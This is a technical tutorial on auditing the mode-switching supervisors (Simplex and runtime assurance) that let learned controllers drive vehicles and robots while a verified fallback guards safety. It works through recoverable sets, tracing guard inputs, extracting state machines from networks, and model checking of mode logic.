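# Auditing the mode-switching logic around learned controllers

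## What a supervisor around a learned controller does and what an audit asks

A supervisor is the explicit logic that decides which of several controllers may act on a machine at a given moment. Engineers add one when they want the performance of a controller they cannot verify, such as a neural network trained to drive a car or fly a drone. This learned controller outputs commands, and the supervisor passes them on while the machine is far enough from danger. Otherwise, the supervisor hands control to a fallback controller simple enough to analyse. An auditor checks what the supervisor permits and whether that keeps the machine safe when the learned controller outputs a bad command.

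### The Simplex architecture

The basic form of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture. It places a learned controller, a fallback controller, a monitor and a switch around the plant (the physical system under control). In every control cycle, the learned controller computes a command from the latest measurements, and the monitor predicts the state that command would put the plant in. If the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe from that state, the switch passes the learned controller's command to the plant. Otherwise, it sends the fallback controller's command. The supervisor consists of the monitor and the switch, together with any modes, timers and priorities that govern them.

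Some documents call the learned controller the advanced, primary, complex or high-performance controller, and the fallback the baseline, backup, safety or high-assurance controller. The wider family of methods is called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) surveys these methods, including filters that alter an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing it.

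The pattern is older than its use with neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wrote for factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because an upgrade might halt everything. Running copies on several computers and taking the majority output did not help, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, while upgrading the majority lets a bug in the new version cause the system to fail. Simplex let the new module run while a trusted one monitored it. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted bugs into the control software, and the new code could improve the balancing but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method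 to a chemical vapour deposition process for making semiconductors.

Sha gave the general argument in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The easiest illustration is sorting a list, which Sha uses in a later restatement, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The fast program may still run, provided that it can only rearrange the items, and a quick check then tests whether its result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

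Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's answer was to judge the state the command leads to. The supervisor rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

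This argument applies whether the untrusted component is a person or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and an automatic system rolled the diving aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), Phan and colleagues applied the same approach to a neural network with the Neural Simplex Architecture, which pairs the network with a verified fallback and a module that switches between them.

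The pattern suits networks because verifying a network directly is so difficult. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on obstacle detection in self-driving cars that Sha co-wrote, points out that changing one pixel can drastically alter a network's output and that formal verification does not scale to the large networks in modern driving software. With a supervisor, engineers can verify the supervisor instead. Hobbs and colleagues note that this verification becomes no harder as the untrusted controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes, which matters for a network they retrain often. They also warn that a supervisor is no substitute for some confidence in the controller it supervises.

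### Modes, guards and two sets of states

An auditor needs a model that covers both the switching and the physics, usually a hybrid automaton. A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes. Each mode *q* has an equation of motion, *x*′ = *f*<sub>q</sub>(*x*, *u*), where *x* is the state of the plant (a list of numbers such as position and speed), *x*′ is its rate of change, and *u* is the command. Each permitted switch has a guard, a condition on *x* that must hold before the switch can happen. In a thermostat, for example, the temperature rises in the mode "heater on" and falls in the mode "heater off", and the guard on each switch is a temperature threshold.

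It matters in an audit that a guard permits a switch but does not force it. A separate condition on each mode sets how long the system may stay in it. If the modeller leaves that condition out, the model includes runs in which the guard for braking holds but the vehicle never brakes.

The safe set *S* contains every plant state that violates no safety requirement. Being in *S* now is a weak assurance. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour: it has not hit anything, and it is about to. The recoverable set *R* leaves such states out. Write *x*<sub>F</sub>(*t*; *x*) for the state that the plant reaches *t* seconds after the fallback controller takes over at *x*. Then

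*R* = { *x* : *x*<sub>F</sub>(*t*; *x*) is in *S* for all *t* ≥ 0 }.

If something outside the supervisor's control also moves, such as another vehicle, the condition has to hold for everything it might do. *R* always lies inside *S* and depends on the fallback, so better brakes make it larger. Hobbs and colleagues call *S* the constraint set and use "safe set" for *R*, so an auditor who reads "the system stays in the safe set" has to find out whether the writer meant *S* or *R*.

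### A vehicle that follows another

In this example, one vehicle follows another along a single lane. The gap between them is *d*, the follower's speed is *v*, and the lead vehicle's speed is *w*, which is never negative. A neural network chooses the follower's speed, but the engine and brakes can only produce an acceleration *a* between −*b* (full braking) and *A* (full throttle). The supervisor has three modes.

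| Mode | Who sets the speed | Motion | Guard for leaving | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network drives | Learned controller | *d*′ = *w* − *v*; *v*′ = *a*, with −*b* ≤ *a* ≤ *A* | *d* ≤ *v*²/(2*b*) + *m* | Brake |
| Brake | Fallback controller | *d*′ = *w* − *v*; *v*′ = −*b* | *v* = 0 | Stopped |
| Stopped | Supervisor, holding the brake | *d*′ = *w*; *v* = 0 | *d* ≥ *r* | Network drives |

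The safe set is *d* > 0, where the vehicles do not touch. In the worst case, the vehicle in front may stop dead at any moment, so the follower needs its whole stopping distance and the recoverable set *R* is the set of states with *d* > *v*²/(2*b*). With brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the gap must exceed 10 metres at 10 m/s, 40 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. A real vehicle in front also needs some distance to stop. A designer who counts on this can let the follower drive closer, but has to make an assumption about the other vehicle's brakes.

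The margin *m* in the first guard covers what the network can do between checks. The restart gap *r* is larger than *m* because otherwise the vehicle would set off and immediately brake again. Once this supervisor starts braking, it continues until the vehicle stops, even if the road clears. Hobbs and colleagues call such a design latched; an unlatched one returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the switch ends.

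### The two audit questions

An auditor first checks whether a person can inspect the mode logic without understanding the network. In this design they can, because the network appears in the table only as the letter *a* with a range attached, and every guard refers to a gap or a speed. The person doesn't need to know the network's weights, its training data or why it selects one speed over another. The answer would be less clear if a guard relied on the network's confidence in its own output, or if a learned detector estimated the gap.

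The second question is whether the mode logic limits what the network can cause. To do so, it must keep the vehicle in the safe set for every sequence of commands the network could issue. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for machines that contain large general-purpose models, and it separates a controller's capability from its authority to affect the physical system. Both audit questions concern authority, which does not depend on how capable the network is.

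A yes to the first question does not guarantee a yes to the second. If the guard for braking is replaced with a simpler one, "brake when the gap is 30 metres or less", the logic becomes even easier to read. A reviewer can confirm that every mode has an exit and that the switch to braking happens exactly when the specification requires it. But if the network holds 20 m/s toward a stationary vehicle, the brakes come on at 30 metres, the controlled vehicle needs 40 to stop, and it hits the other at 10 m/s. The network did nothing unusual, and the supervisor worked as written. The fault lies in the relation between the guard and the physics, and reading the modes will not reveal it. The original formula can fail in the same way if a wet road cuts the braking from 5 to 3 m/s², because the stopping distance from 20 m/s then grows from 40 metres to about 67.

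A bound also depends on conditions that a mode table does not show. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the supervisor or the fallback, the trusted parts run on time, and the fallback works correctly despite the faults that the design assumes. The second is easy to overlook. If the network shares a processor with the supervisor and takes more computing time than planned, a correct guard may take effect too late. As a remedy, Sha and colleagues had already suggested in 1995 that the safety software get higher processor priority than the software it guards.

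### Where the burden of proof lies

Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches to obtaining the bound. One requires extensive verification of the fallback controller, the monitor and the switching logic, in order to certify a system whose main controller cannot be verified to current standards. The survey connects this approach with an ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft. The other requires no assumptions about the fallback. The supervisor simulates the fallback's proposed manoeuvre while the machine runs, relies on it only if the simulation stays safe, and otherwise reverts to the last manoeuvre that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) developed this idea because many controllers that work well in practice, including neural networks, are hard to verify in advance. Hobbs and colleagues hold that both approaches can provide formal guarantees.

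The choice changes what an auditor has to read. For the following vehicle, designers in the first school would prove once that full braking from any state in *R* stops the vehicle in time, and the auditor would check that proof and compare it with the guard. In the second school, the fallback could be another network that plans a swerve onto the hard shoulder. The auditor could ignore how that network plans, but would have to trust the simulation, its vehicle model and its running time.

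Each school has fair criticisms of the other. Computing *R* in advance can become intractable for complex systems, and the computed set is often much smaller than the true one, so the supervisor intervenes unnecessarily. Run-time checks avoid these problems, but a long simulated manoeuvre is sensitive to noise, and the check may miss its deadline on a small onboard computer. The second school also still assumes a great deal about the plant, even though it assumes nothing about the fallback.

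A recent experiment from the first school shows how much can depend on the model of the plant. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, put a Simplex supervisor on a wheeled robot intended for pavement deliveries. The safety requirement was to stay within 1 metre of the planned path. The fallback was a simple path-following rule with a slower and a faster setting. Before the robot moved, they computed the states from which each setting would bring it back without breaking the limit, which took about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop. Every 50 milliseconds, the supervisor on the robot predicted the state that the proposed command would lead to and checked whether it was one of the recoverable states. The check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

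In a simulation that used the same equations as the advance computation, the supervisor needed to look only one control step ahead. Across 4,000 runs in which the researchers deliberately reversed the steering for three seconds, the largest deviation was 0.98 metres. On the physical robot, the same one-step check failed in every configuration, with peak deviations between 5.4 and 11.4 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. When the supervisor looked 15 steps ahead, the robot stayed within 0.69 metres in every test. The failing and successful runs on the robot used the same modes and the same form of guards, and differed only in the number of steps, so an auditor who had read the logic and found it clear would have been equally satisfied with both.

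Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network trained to imitate recorded manual driving control the robot. With a 12-step prediction, the robot completed three runs on an urban test track and strayed at most 0.41 metres, excluding the start and end of the track. The fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Because the network drove well, these runs provide little evidence about what would happen with one that drives badly, and the tests with injected faults bear more directly on the second audit question. The researchers also chose the 12 steps by trial, after 10 proved too few in two of the nine combinations of fallback setting and path curvature. They leave replacing that tuning with a certified bound to future work.

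## Separating the mode logic from the learned part

To inspect the mode logic apart from the network, an auditor first has to find all of it. The auditor can start with the mode table in a design document, but the code the machine runs may differ from that table, so the auditor builds a second table from the code and the wiring and compares the two.

### Drawing the boundary

The auditor first lists every mode, guard, timer, priority and default. A priority determines which switch happens when two guards hold at once. A default is what the supervisor does when nothing else applies, for example at power-up or when a sensor stops responding.

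Next, the auditor traces each guard's inputs back through the software to their origins and marks each input as measured, computed by ordinary code, or produced by a learned component. An input counts as learned if a network contributes to it at any point. For example, the average of a network's last ten outputs counts as learned, even though ordinary code computes the average.

The last step is to record which programs the hardware and operating system allow to write to the actuators (here, the engine and brakes) in each mode. If the computer running the network can still send messages in the braking mode on a data line it shares with the brakes, it has access in that mode, even if the design gives it no role there.

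Suppose that in the following vehicle, a radar measures the gap, ordinary code computes the speed from wheel sensors, and a conventional regulator converts the network's speed command into throttle and braking. The finished table is then:

| Item | Rule | Source | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, network drives → brake | *d* ≤ *v*²/(2*b*) + *m* | *d*: radar; *v*: wheel sensors; *b*, *m*: stored constants | Measured; ordinary code |
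| Guard, brake → stopped | *v* = 0 | Wheel sensors | Ordinary code |
| Guard, stopped → network drives | *d* ≥ *r* | *d*: radar; *r*: stored constant | Measured; ordinary code |
| Timer, interval between checks | Not specified | Processor clock | Measured |
| Timer, maximum age of a radar reading | Not specified | – | – |
| Priority | None, as each mode has one exit | – | – |
| Default at power-up | Not specified | – | – |
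| Actuator access, network drives | Engine and brakes | Network's speed command, through the regulator | Learned |
| Actuator access, brake | Brakes | Fallback controller | Ordinary code |
| Actuator access, stopped | Brakes | Supervisor | Ordinary code |

The network's speed command is the only learned entry, and no guard uses it. The design does not specify the interval between checks, the maximum age of a radar reading, or the mode at power-up. Without the interval, nobody can tell whether the margin *m* is large enough. Without an age limit, the supervisor might act on a reading that is half a second old, and in that time a vehicle at 20 m/s gets 10 metres closer to a stationary vehicle ahead. If the supervisor powers up in the mode "network drives", the network can move the vehicle before the first radar reading arrives. Tracing the inputs also shows that *b* is a stored constant, so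 the guard does not adjust to a wet road.

### Modes that nobody listed

A program can have modes that its code never names. *ROSInfer* (Dürschmid, Timperley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. One of Autoware's trajectory-planning components runs a loop ten times a second but sends nothing until a variable called g_pose_set becomes true, which happens when the first position message arrives. The component therefore has a waiting mode and a sending mode. In the version studied, no other component sent the position message, so this one would have waited forever.

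Flags like this one can sit in many different modules. Dürschmid and colleagues built a tool that finds them by searching source code for shared variables that control whether a component sends a message. Compared with 149 handmade models, the tool found 34 of 48 state variables (70.8%) and 45 of 65 state transitions (69.2%), so a person still has to find about three in ten. People miss things too. When two of the researchers separately modelled the same 21 components, they agreed completely on 86% of them, and in one case a researcher had overlooked a type of message-sending behaviour. It would therefore make sense for two auditors to draw up the table independently.

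Physical limits create modes too. When a controller commands more braking than the brakes can deliver, the vehicle slows at *b* regardless of the command, and a different equation of motion applies. A limit on how fast the braking force can change has a similar effect. If the brakes take 0.4 seconds to build up steadily to full force, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 44 metres instead of 40. A mode table that goes straight from "network drives" to full braking omits this build-up.

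An audit should also look for memory that survives a switch. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (2018) defines a robot's state machine to include not only the named states but also program variables that the controllers update and the transition rules read. Two runs can therefore be in the same named state with the same sensor readings and still switch differently. Many conventional controllers also keep a running total of past errors. If the fallback's total builds up while the network is in control, its first command after the switch may be very different from its first command after a fresh start, and an analysis that assumed a fresh start would not cover it. The fallback in the example avoids this problem because it always brakes fully.

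Timeouts are easy to miss because they are often set in a sensor's own software. A radar driver might repeat the last reading for 200 milliseconds before it reports a fault. During that time the supervisor runs on old data, which is effectively a separate mode.

Finally, a network can learn mode-like behaviour that appears nowhere in the code. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, analysed networks that play Atari games. The one that played Bowling performed a fixed opening sequence and then repeated a loop of actions, ignoring the picture on the screen. This was not obvious from watching it play. *A2* (2019) extracts cyclic switching from networks for rejecting disturbances. Such internal modes don't affect the safety argument if the bound holds for every command the network could issue. But if the argument assumes, for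 example, that the network slows down near junctions, an internal mode in which it doesn't could invalidate the argument.

### Three grades of separability

Once the table is complete, the auditor can judge how much of the logic is readable. The logic is most readable when an explicit switch acts on measured variables, as in the following vehicle. The auditor can then read every mode and guard, and can use a sensor recording to work out which mode the supervisor should have been in at any moment.

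An explicit switch can also act on learned signals, for example if a camera and a trained detector replace the radar. The auditor can still read the modes, the possible transitions between them and what controls the actuators in each. The guard looks the same, but it no longer shows when the switch will happen on the road. If the detector reports a gap of 40 metres when the true gap is 25, then at 20 m/s (leaving the margin *m* aside) the brakes come on 15 metres too late, and the vehicle hits a stationary one at about 12 m/s. The mode logic limits what the network can cause only if someone can also limit the detector's error. A network's own output can also enter a guard less obviously. In ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the previous advice helps determine which network runs next.

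The hardest case is a learned switch, where a network picks among controllers. In *Program Machine Policy* (2023), each mode is a short, human-readable program, and a neural network selects the next mode. The paper calls this policy only partially or locally interpretable, since a reader can follow what happens only after the network has selected a program. An auditor can therefore check what each mode does and which actuators it can reach, but has to assume that the network may select any mode at any moment. One remedy is to treat the learned switch and all its modes as a single learned controller and put a supervisor with measured guards around it.

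An auditor can't settle the grade from the name of a block in a diagram. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) describes a design called HYDRA that keeps a library of fixed models, each valid for a stated range of conditions. A component called the Governor selects one of them or blends several. The Governor could be a classical filter or a trained gate, so an auditor would have to inspect it to find out whether the switch is learned.

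### Extracting a state machine from a network

When a network does the switching, or might have modes of its own, an auditor can try to extract a finite-state machine, which imitates the network using a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. Koul and colleagues did this for recurrent networks, which carry a memory (a list of numbers) from one step to the next. They trained one small network to compress this memory into units that can only take the values −1, 0 and 1, and another to do the same for the features computed from the input. The recurrent network then had a finite number of possible memory states. They ran it, recorded every move from one state to the next in a table, and merged equivalent states. *Program Machine Policy* applies the same approach to its learned switch.

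In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second network, with a fixed number of memory states, to imitate the first. Their tasks involve planning with incomplete information. The table below compares the scores of the networks and the extracted machines. Higher scores are better.

| Work | Task | Network's score | Extracted machine's score | Memory states |
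|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koul and colleagues | Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 |
| Koul and colleagues | Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 |
| Koul and colleagues | Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |
| Hudák and colleagues | Maze | 8.86 | 8.54 | 3 |
| Hudák and colleagues | Evasion | 0.85 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Hudák and colleagues | Drone | 0.61 | 0.58 | 3 |

The losses were larger when Hudák and colleagues used one controller for many versions of the same environment. In one such task, the gap widened as the network improved. It disappeared when they let the imitating network use continuous memory, so the small number of states had caused it.

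A smaller machine isn't always easier to understand. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging equivalent states lumps together situations that look quite different to a person. Merging can also lower performance. On a simulated spacecraft-landing task, a machine with 1,389 states scored 205, while its merged version with 19 states scored 147. On a pole-balancing task, merging left the score unchanged at 500.

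All these figures compare scores, but equal scores do not establish that the machine and the network act alike in the same situation, which is what an auditor needs to know. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained networks independently on the same task and extracted a set of condition–action rules from each. The rule sets of two networks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. Yet in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. An auditor who has extracted rules from one network should therefore not rely on them after engineers retrain it. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) argues that the way a network was trained also biases any experiment measuring the quality of an extraction.

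Proofs can establish more than test scores can, at least for tasks made of discrete symbols. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained networks to add, to multiply and to simulate arbitrary computer programs on a grid of symbols. They extracted eight controllers and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to generate proofs that each one is equivalent to the intended algorithm for inputs of any length. The proofs cover the extracted controllers. Extending them to the networks requires assuming, for example, that a network's memory will follow the extracted pattern on every future run. The researchers have test results that support this assumption, but no proof.

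They also built faulty controllers that reproduce every correct trace up to the training length but stop too early on longer inputs. More generally, they proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such controllers, how long the test inputs must be for agreement on all of them to guarantee agreement on every input.

Hudák and colleagues avoid the gap between machine and network by making the extracted controller the end product. They evaluate it formally against a model of the environment, so the result applies directly to the controller that would run. This approach loses some performance and requires an environment model. If the network remains the controller, an auditor can use an extracted machine to find modes worth investigating, but not to rule out others.

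### Why observation misses rare modes

In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The extracted machine never pressed it, and the game timed out. Koul and colleagues traced the lost points to situations that rarely occur in play, which the compressed memory reproduced poorly.

An auditor who infers a supervisor's modes from recorded runs faces the same difficulty. If a mode occurs in a fraction *r* of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that *N* runs all miss it is

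(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested this formula on simulation programs rather than supervisors. One of the simulated systems was a cart on a track with a wall that stops it. To pass a test, a program that left out the wall but was otherwise exact had to reproduce 40 runs with random commands. When the wall was far enough away that about 1% of runs reached it, the formula predicted that the faulty program would pass 66.2% of the time, and it passed 66.7% of 300 tests. With a nearer wall, which 13.5% of runs reached, it passed 0.3%, as predicted. Requiring a closer numerical match made no difference, because the program was exact wherever the cart did not touch the wall.

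In a second experiment, language models (GPT-5.4 and a smaller version) wrote the program from 40 recorded runs and a description that did not mention the wall. In 20 independent samples, no run happened to touch the wall, and all 20 programs passed the test even though they left it out. A more capable model would not solve this, because such a sample contains no evidence of the wall, so the information has to come from the specification or from prior knowledge. When the sample included contacts with the wall, the models wrote the correct rule in all 20 attempts at the main setting. But they failed in all 156 attempts when the mode was a two-dimensional region instead of a single boundary, so even examples of a mode may not be enough for a model to write its rule correctly.

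By the same formula, an auditor needs 299 runs to reduce the chance of missing a mode that occurs in 1% of runs to 5%, and about 30,000 for a mode that occurs once in 10,000 runs. These numbers hold only if the test runs resemble later use. In Aguilar Martín's experiment, random commands took the cart to the wall in about 1% of runs, but a planner that relied on the faulty program drove into it every time and stayed there. A retrained network could likewise make a rare mode common. The auditor should therefore take the list of modes from the code and use recorded runs to check it. Dürschmid and colleagues chose to analyse source code for similar reasons, since recorded runs reveal only correlations and, for complex systems, take a long time to analyse or cover little of the behaviour.

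### Shared sensors, processors and power

Even if no guard has a learned input, the network and the supervisor may depend on the same parts. A supervisor helps only if the fault that causes a bad command does not also disable it. For example, the network in the following vehicle may use the same radar as the guard. If that radar misses the vehicle in front, the network may speed up, and the supervisor will not brake.

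Suppose, to use made-up figures, that the network issues a dangerous command in 1 hour out of 100, and the supervisor fails to respond to 1 in 1,000 such commands. If these failures are independent, they coincide in 1 hour out of 100,000. If a radar fault also causes both failures in 1 hour out of 10,000, they coincide in 11 hours out of 100,000.

Shared memory and power create similar links. If the network's program can write to the supervisor's memory, a bug could change the stored value of *b* from 5 to 50 m/s². At 20 m/s, the guard would then wait until the gap was 4 metres plus the margin, although the vehicle still needs 40 metres to stop. A sudden load on the network's processor could also pull down a shared power supply and restart the supervisor. The unspecified default at power-up would then determine which controller drives. Sha's warning about late supervisors concerned another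 shared resource, processor time.

Spotorno and colleagues point out that dividing a system into modules does not by itself establish independence. For HYDRA, they say that engineers would still have to analyse interference through timing, memory and communication, as well as common causes of failure in sensors, preprocessing, hardware, data and tools. Data is an easily overlooked common cause. If engineers set the supervisor's margins using the same recorded drives that trained the network, and none of those drives took place on ice, the supervisor and the network may both fail on the first icy road.

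An auditor can cover this by adding a column to the table that names the sensor, processor, memory and power supply behind each row. Wherever the network uses the same part, the designers need to show that the part's failure is harmless or provide a separate one. A hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated partitions, can help with shared memory and processor time. A later section describes an experiment with one. For the shared radar, the vehicle would need a second way to measure the gap.

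## Checking the mode logic on its own

Once an auditor has a complete table of modes, guards, timers and priorities, a model checker can search it for faults that a reader would miss. The auditor turns the table into a small model and writes down the properties the model should have, and the checker looks for a violation in every state the model can reach. The search can run without the neural network or the vehicle's equations of motion because the auditor replaces both with inputs that may take any value at any step.

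### Replacing the network and the plant with free inputs

In the following vehicle, every guard compares the gap or the speed with a threshold. The mode logic depends only on the results of these comparisons, so three true-or-false inputs can stand in for the numbers:

- *near*: the gap is at or below the braking threshold (*d* ≤ *v*²/(2*b*) + *m*)
- *halted*: the vehicle is stationary (*v* = 0)
- *clear*: the gap is large enough to restart (*d* ≥ *r*)

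The auditor can leave the network's speed command out of the model because no guard reads it. That leaves three modes and eight combinations of inputs, or 24 cases. The model checker starts from the initial mode, works out which mode follows under each combination, and repeats this from every new state until there are no new ones. Since the design doesn't specify a mode at power-up, the auditor has to ask for one or let the model start in any of the three. If the checker reaches a state that violates a property, it prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of inputs that led there.

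Real supervisors have far more states, so some model checkers represent whole sets of states as logical formulas instead of storing each one. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) reports using one such program, NuSMV, on models with more than 10<sup>120</sup> reachable states. Numeric variables are a bigger obstacle than modes, since even a few integers with wide ranges can make the search impractical. In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues describe meeting this problem in the mode logic of an aircraft's flight-guidance system. They spent a few hours replacing each comparison of altitudes with a single true-or-false input, and could then check almost any property in minutes.

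A proof about this reduced model applies to any network. Whatever the network does, and however the vehicle moves, the supervisor receives some sequence of values for *near*, *halted* and *clear*, and the model contains every such sequence. In symbols,

runs of the real system ⊆ runs of the model with free inputs.

A safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, therefore holds in the real system if it holds in every run of the model. If a guard depends on a learned signal, such as the network's confidence, the auditor can make that signal a free input too. This reasoning is valid only if the table lists every route from the network into the supervisor, including any shared memory. The code must also match the model, which a later section covers.

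The inclusion doesn't work in reverse. The model also contains runs that no real vehicle could produce, so a violation may be spurious.

Free inputs also leave some real faults undetected. If a designer replaces the braking formula with the flawed 30-metre guard described earlier, the definition of *near* changes but the 24 cases stay the same, so every property that held before still holds. To tell the two guards apart, the auditor needs a proof that includes the plant's motion, which the next section covers.

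### Which properties to check

Most of the properties worth checking apply to any supervisor. For each property, the table gives an example of a fault that checking it would expose in the following vehicle or a modified version of that vehicle.

| Property | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Exactly one transition can fire in each state, counting "stay in this mode" as a transition | Two guards hold at once, and the order of lines in the code decides between them |
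| Every combination of inputs has a defined result | The radar returns no reading, and no rule covers this |
| The supervisor can enter every mode, and can leave every mode not meant to be final | A mistyped condition means that "stopped" has no working exit |
| The more urgent of two simultaneous transitions wins | A driver's request to resume overrides the switch to braking |
| The supervisor can reach the fallback from every mode | Someone adds a parking mode without a transition to "brake" |
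| The display shows the operator the true mode | The panel shows "network drives" while the fallback is braking |

Model checkers accept such properties in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. In one common version, computation tree logic (CTL), AG means "in every state the model can reach", AX means "in every possible next state", and EF means "in this state or some state that can still follow". The most important property of the following vehicle is

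AG((*network drives* ∧ *near*) → AX *brake*).

In words: in every reachable state, if the network is driving and the gap is too small, the next mode is braking. The fifth row of the table becomes

AG EF *brake*,

or "from every reachable state, some sequence of inputs leads to braking".

The second formula is weaker evidence because it requires only that a suitable sequence exists, and with free inputs the program may find a sequence that is physically impossible. To be sure that the fallback takes over when needed, the auditor needs a formula of the first kind for each mode in which the network can act. Free inputs are more informative about dead modes, because if the supervisor can't enter a mode even when the inputs can take any values, it can't enter that mode on the road.

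### The microwave oven

Miller, Whalen and Cofer illustrate the method with the mode logic of a simple microwave oven. The oven starts in a mode called Setup. When someone presses Start with time on the clock, it moves to Cooking if the door is closed and to Suspended if the door is open. While cooking, it reduces the remaining time by one at each step. If someone opens the door or presses Clear, it should move to Suspended. The property to check is

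AG(*Cooking* → *Door Closed*),

meaning that in every reachable state, if the oven is cooking, its door is closed. Within a few seconds, NuSMV found this counterexample:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start pressed | No | Yes | No |
| Door closed | No | Yes | No |
| Cooking time entered | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mode | Setup | Cooking | Cooking |
| Time remaining | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In step 3, the door is open and the oven is still cooking. Two transitions could have fired. One goes from Cooking back to Cooking and counts down the time, and the other goes from Cooking to Suspended when the door is open. The countdown fired because it had priority 1 and the transition to Suspended had priority 2. With more time on the clock, the oven would have kept cooking with its door open until the time ran out. After Miller and colleagues swapped the two priorities, a second run showed that the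 property held in every reachable state.

Each transition looks correct by itself, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time could easily approve the chart. A supervisor for a learned controller could have the same fault if, for example, a routine transition that records data while the network is driving took priority over the switch to braking. Numeric variables can also greatly increase the number of states to check. The oven has only three modes but about 9.8 million reachable states, mainly because the time entered and the time remaining can each take 640 values.

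### Spurious counterexamples and added assumptions

Suppose the auditor of the following vehicle also checks that the supervisor never restarts the network while *near* holds. The model checker reports a violation in which the vehicle is in the mode "stopped", *near* and *clear* are both true, and the network takes over. But for a stationary vehicle, *near* means the gap is at most *m*, and *clear* means it is at least *r*. Since *r* is larger than *m*, they can't both be true, so the counterexample is spurious.

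The auditor could add an assumption that rules out this combination, or the designer could change the restart guard to "*clear* and not *near*" so that the property holds without any assumption. Whalen, Cofer and colleagues (2008), in *Integration of Formal Analysis into a Model-Based Software Development Process*, prefer to change the logic where possible. They run the first check without assumptions, examine each counterexample, and add an assumption only if the logic has no good way to handle the abnormal input. If a faulty wheel sensor reports 20 m/s while the vehicle is stationary, *near* and *clear* can both be true, and the stronger guard keeps the vehicle stopped.

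Assumptions can also invalidate a check. Whalen and colleagues warn that if two assumptions conflict, no state satisfies both, so the check reports every property as true. Consistent assumptions can still be wrong. Whalen and colleagues cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused control software from Ariane 4 that relied on an assumption about lateral velocity shortly after lift-off, which did not hold for Ariane 5.

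Whether an auditor may dismiss a counterexample depends on which component would have to behave strangely to produce it. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) examined Zenuity's software for managing lane changes. A separate planner asks this software to change left, change right or do nothing, and their model allowed any of these three requests at each update. They checked whether the vehicle always moved to the side it had signalled. The model had about 1.5 million reachable states, and the check found a 43-event sequence that violated this requirement in under a second. Earlier work on the same software had shown that the vehicle could signal right, check the traffic on the right, and then move left.

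Engineers might be able to show that a conventional planner never sends the requests in a given counterexample. They usually can't show this for a learned planner, so the auditor should treat the violation as real. A counterexample that requires impossible physics is much safer to dismiss than one that only requires an odd output from the network.

### Properties with "eventually"

Some requirements demand that something good happens in the end. For example, once the following vehicle starts braking, it should eventually stop. In linear temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", this is

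□(*brake* → ◇ *stopped*).

The property fails with free inputs because *halted* may stay false forever, in which case the supervisor never leaves the braking mode. To prove the property, the auditor has to assume that full braking eventually stops the vehicle. This assumption is about the plant and needs separate justification. Proving that the vehicle eventually reaches its destination would require an assumption about the network itself, so the proof would no longer apply to every network.

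Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, show how such assumptions enter a proof. Their supervisor controls an experimental electric vehicle at KTH, a university in Stockholm, which drives from one car park to another. One planner finds paths within the car parks and another finds a path along the road. If a planner or the GPS fails, a safe-stop planner looks for a place to stop, preferably outside the traffic lanes. If that fails too, the supervisor applies the emergency brake. The researchers wrote seven requirements and checked them with the model checker SPIN:

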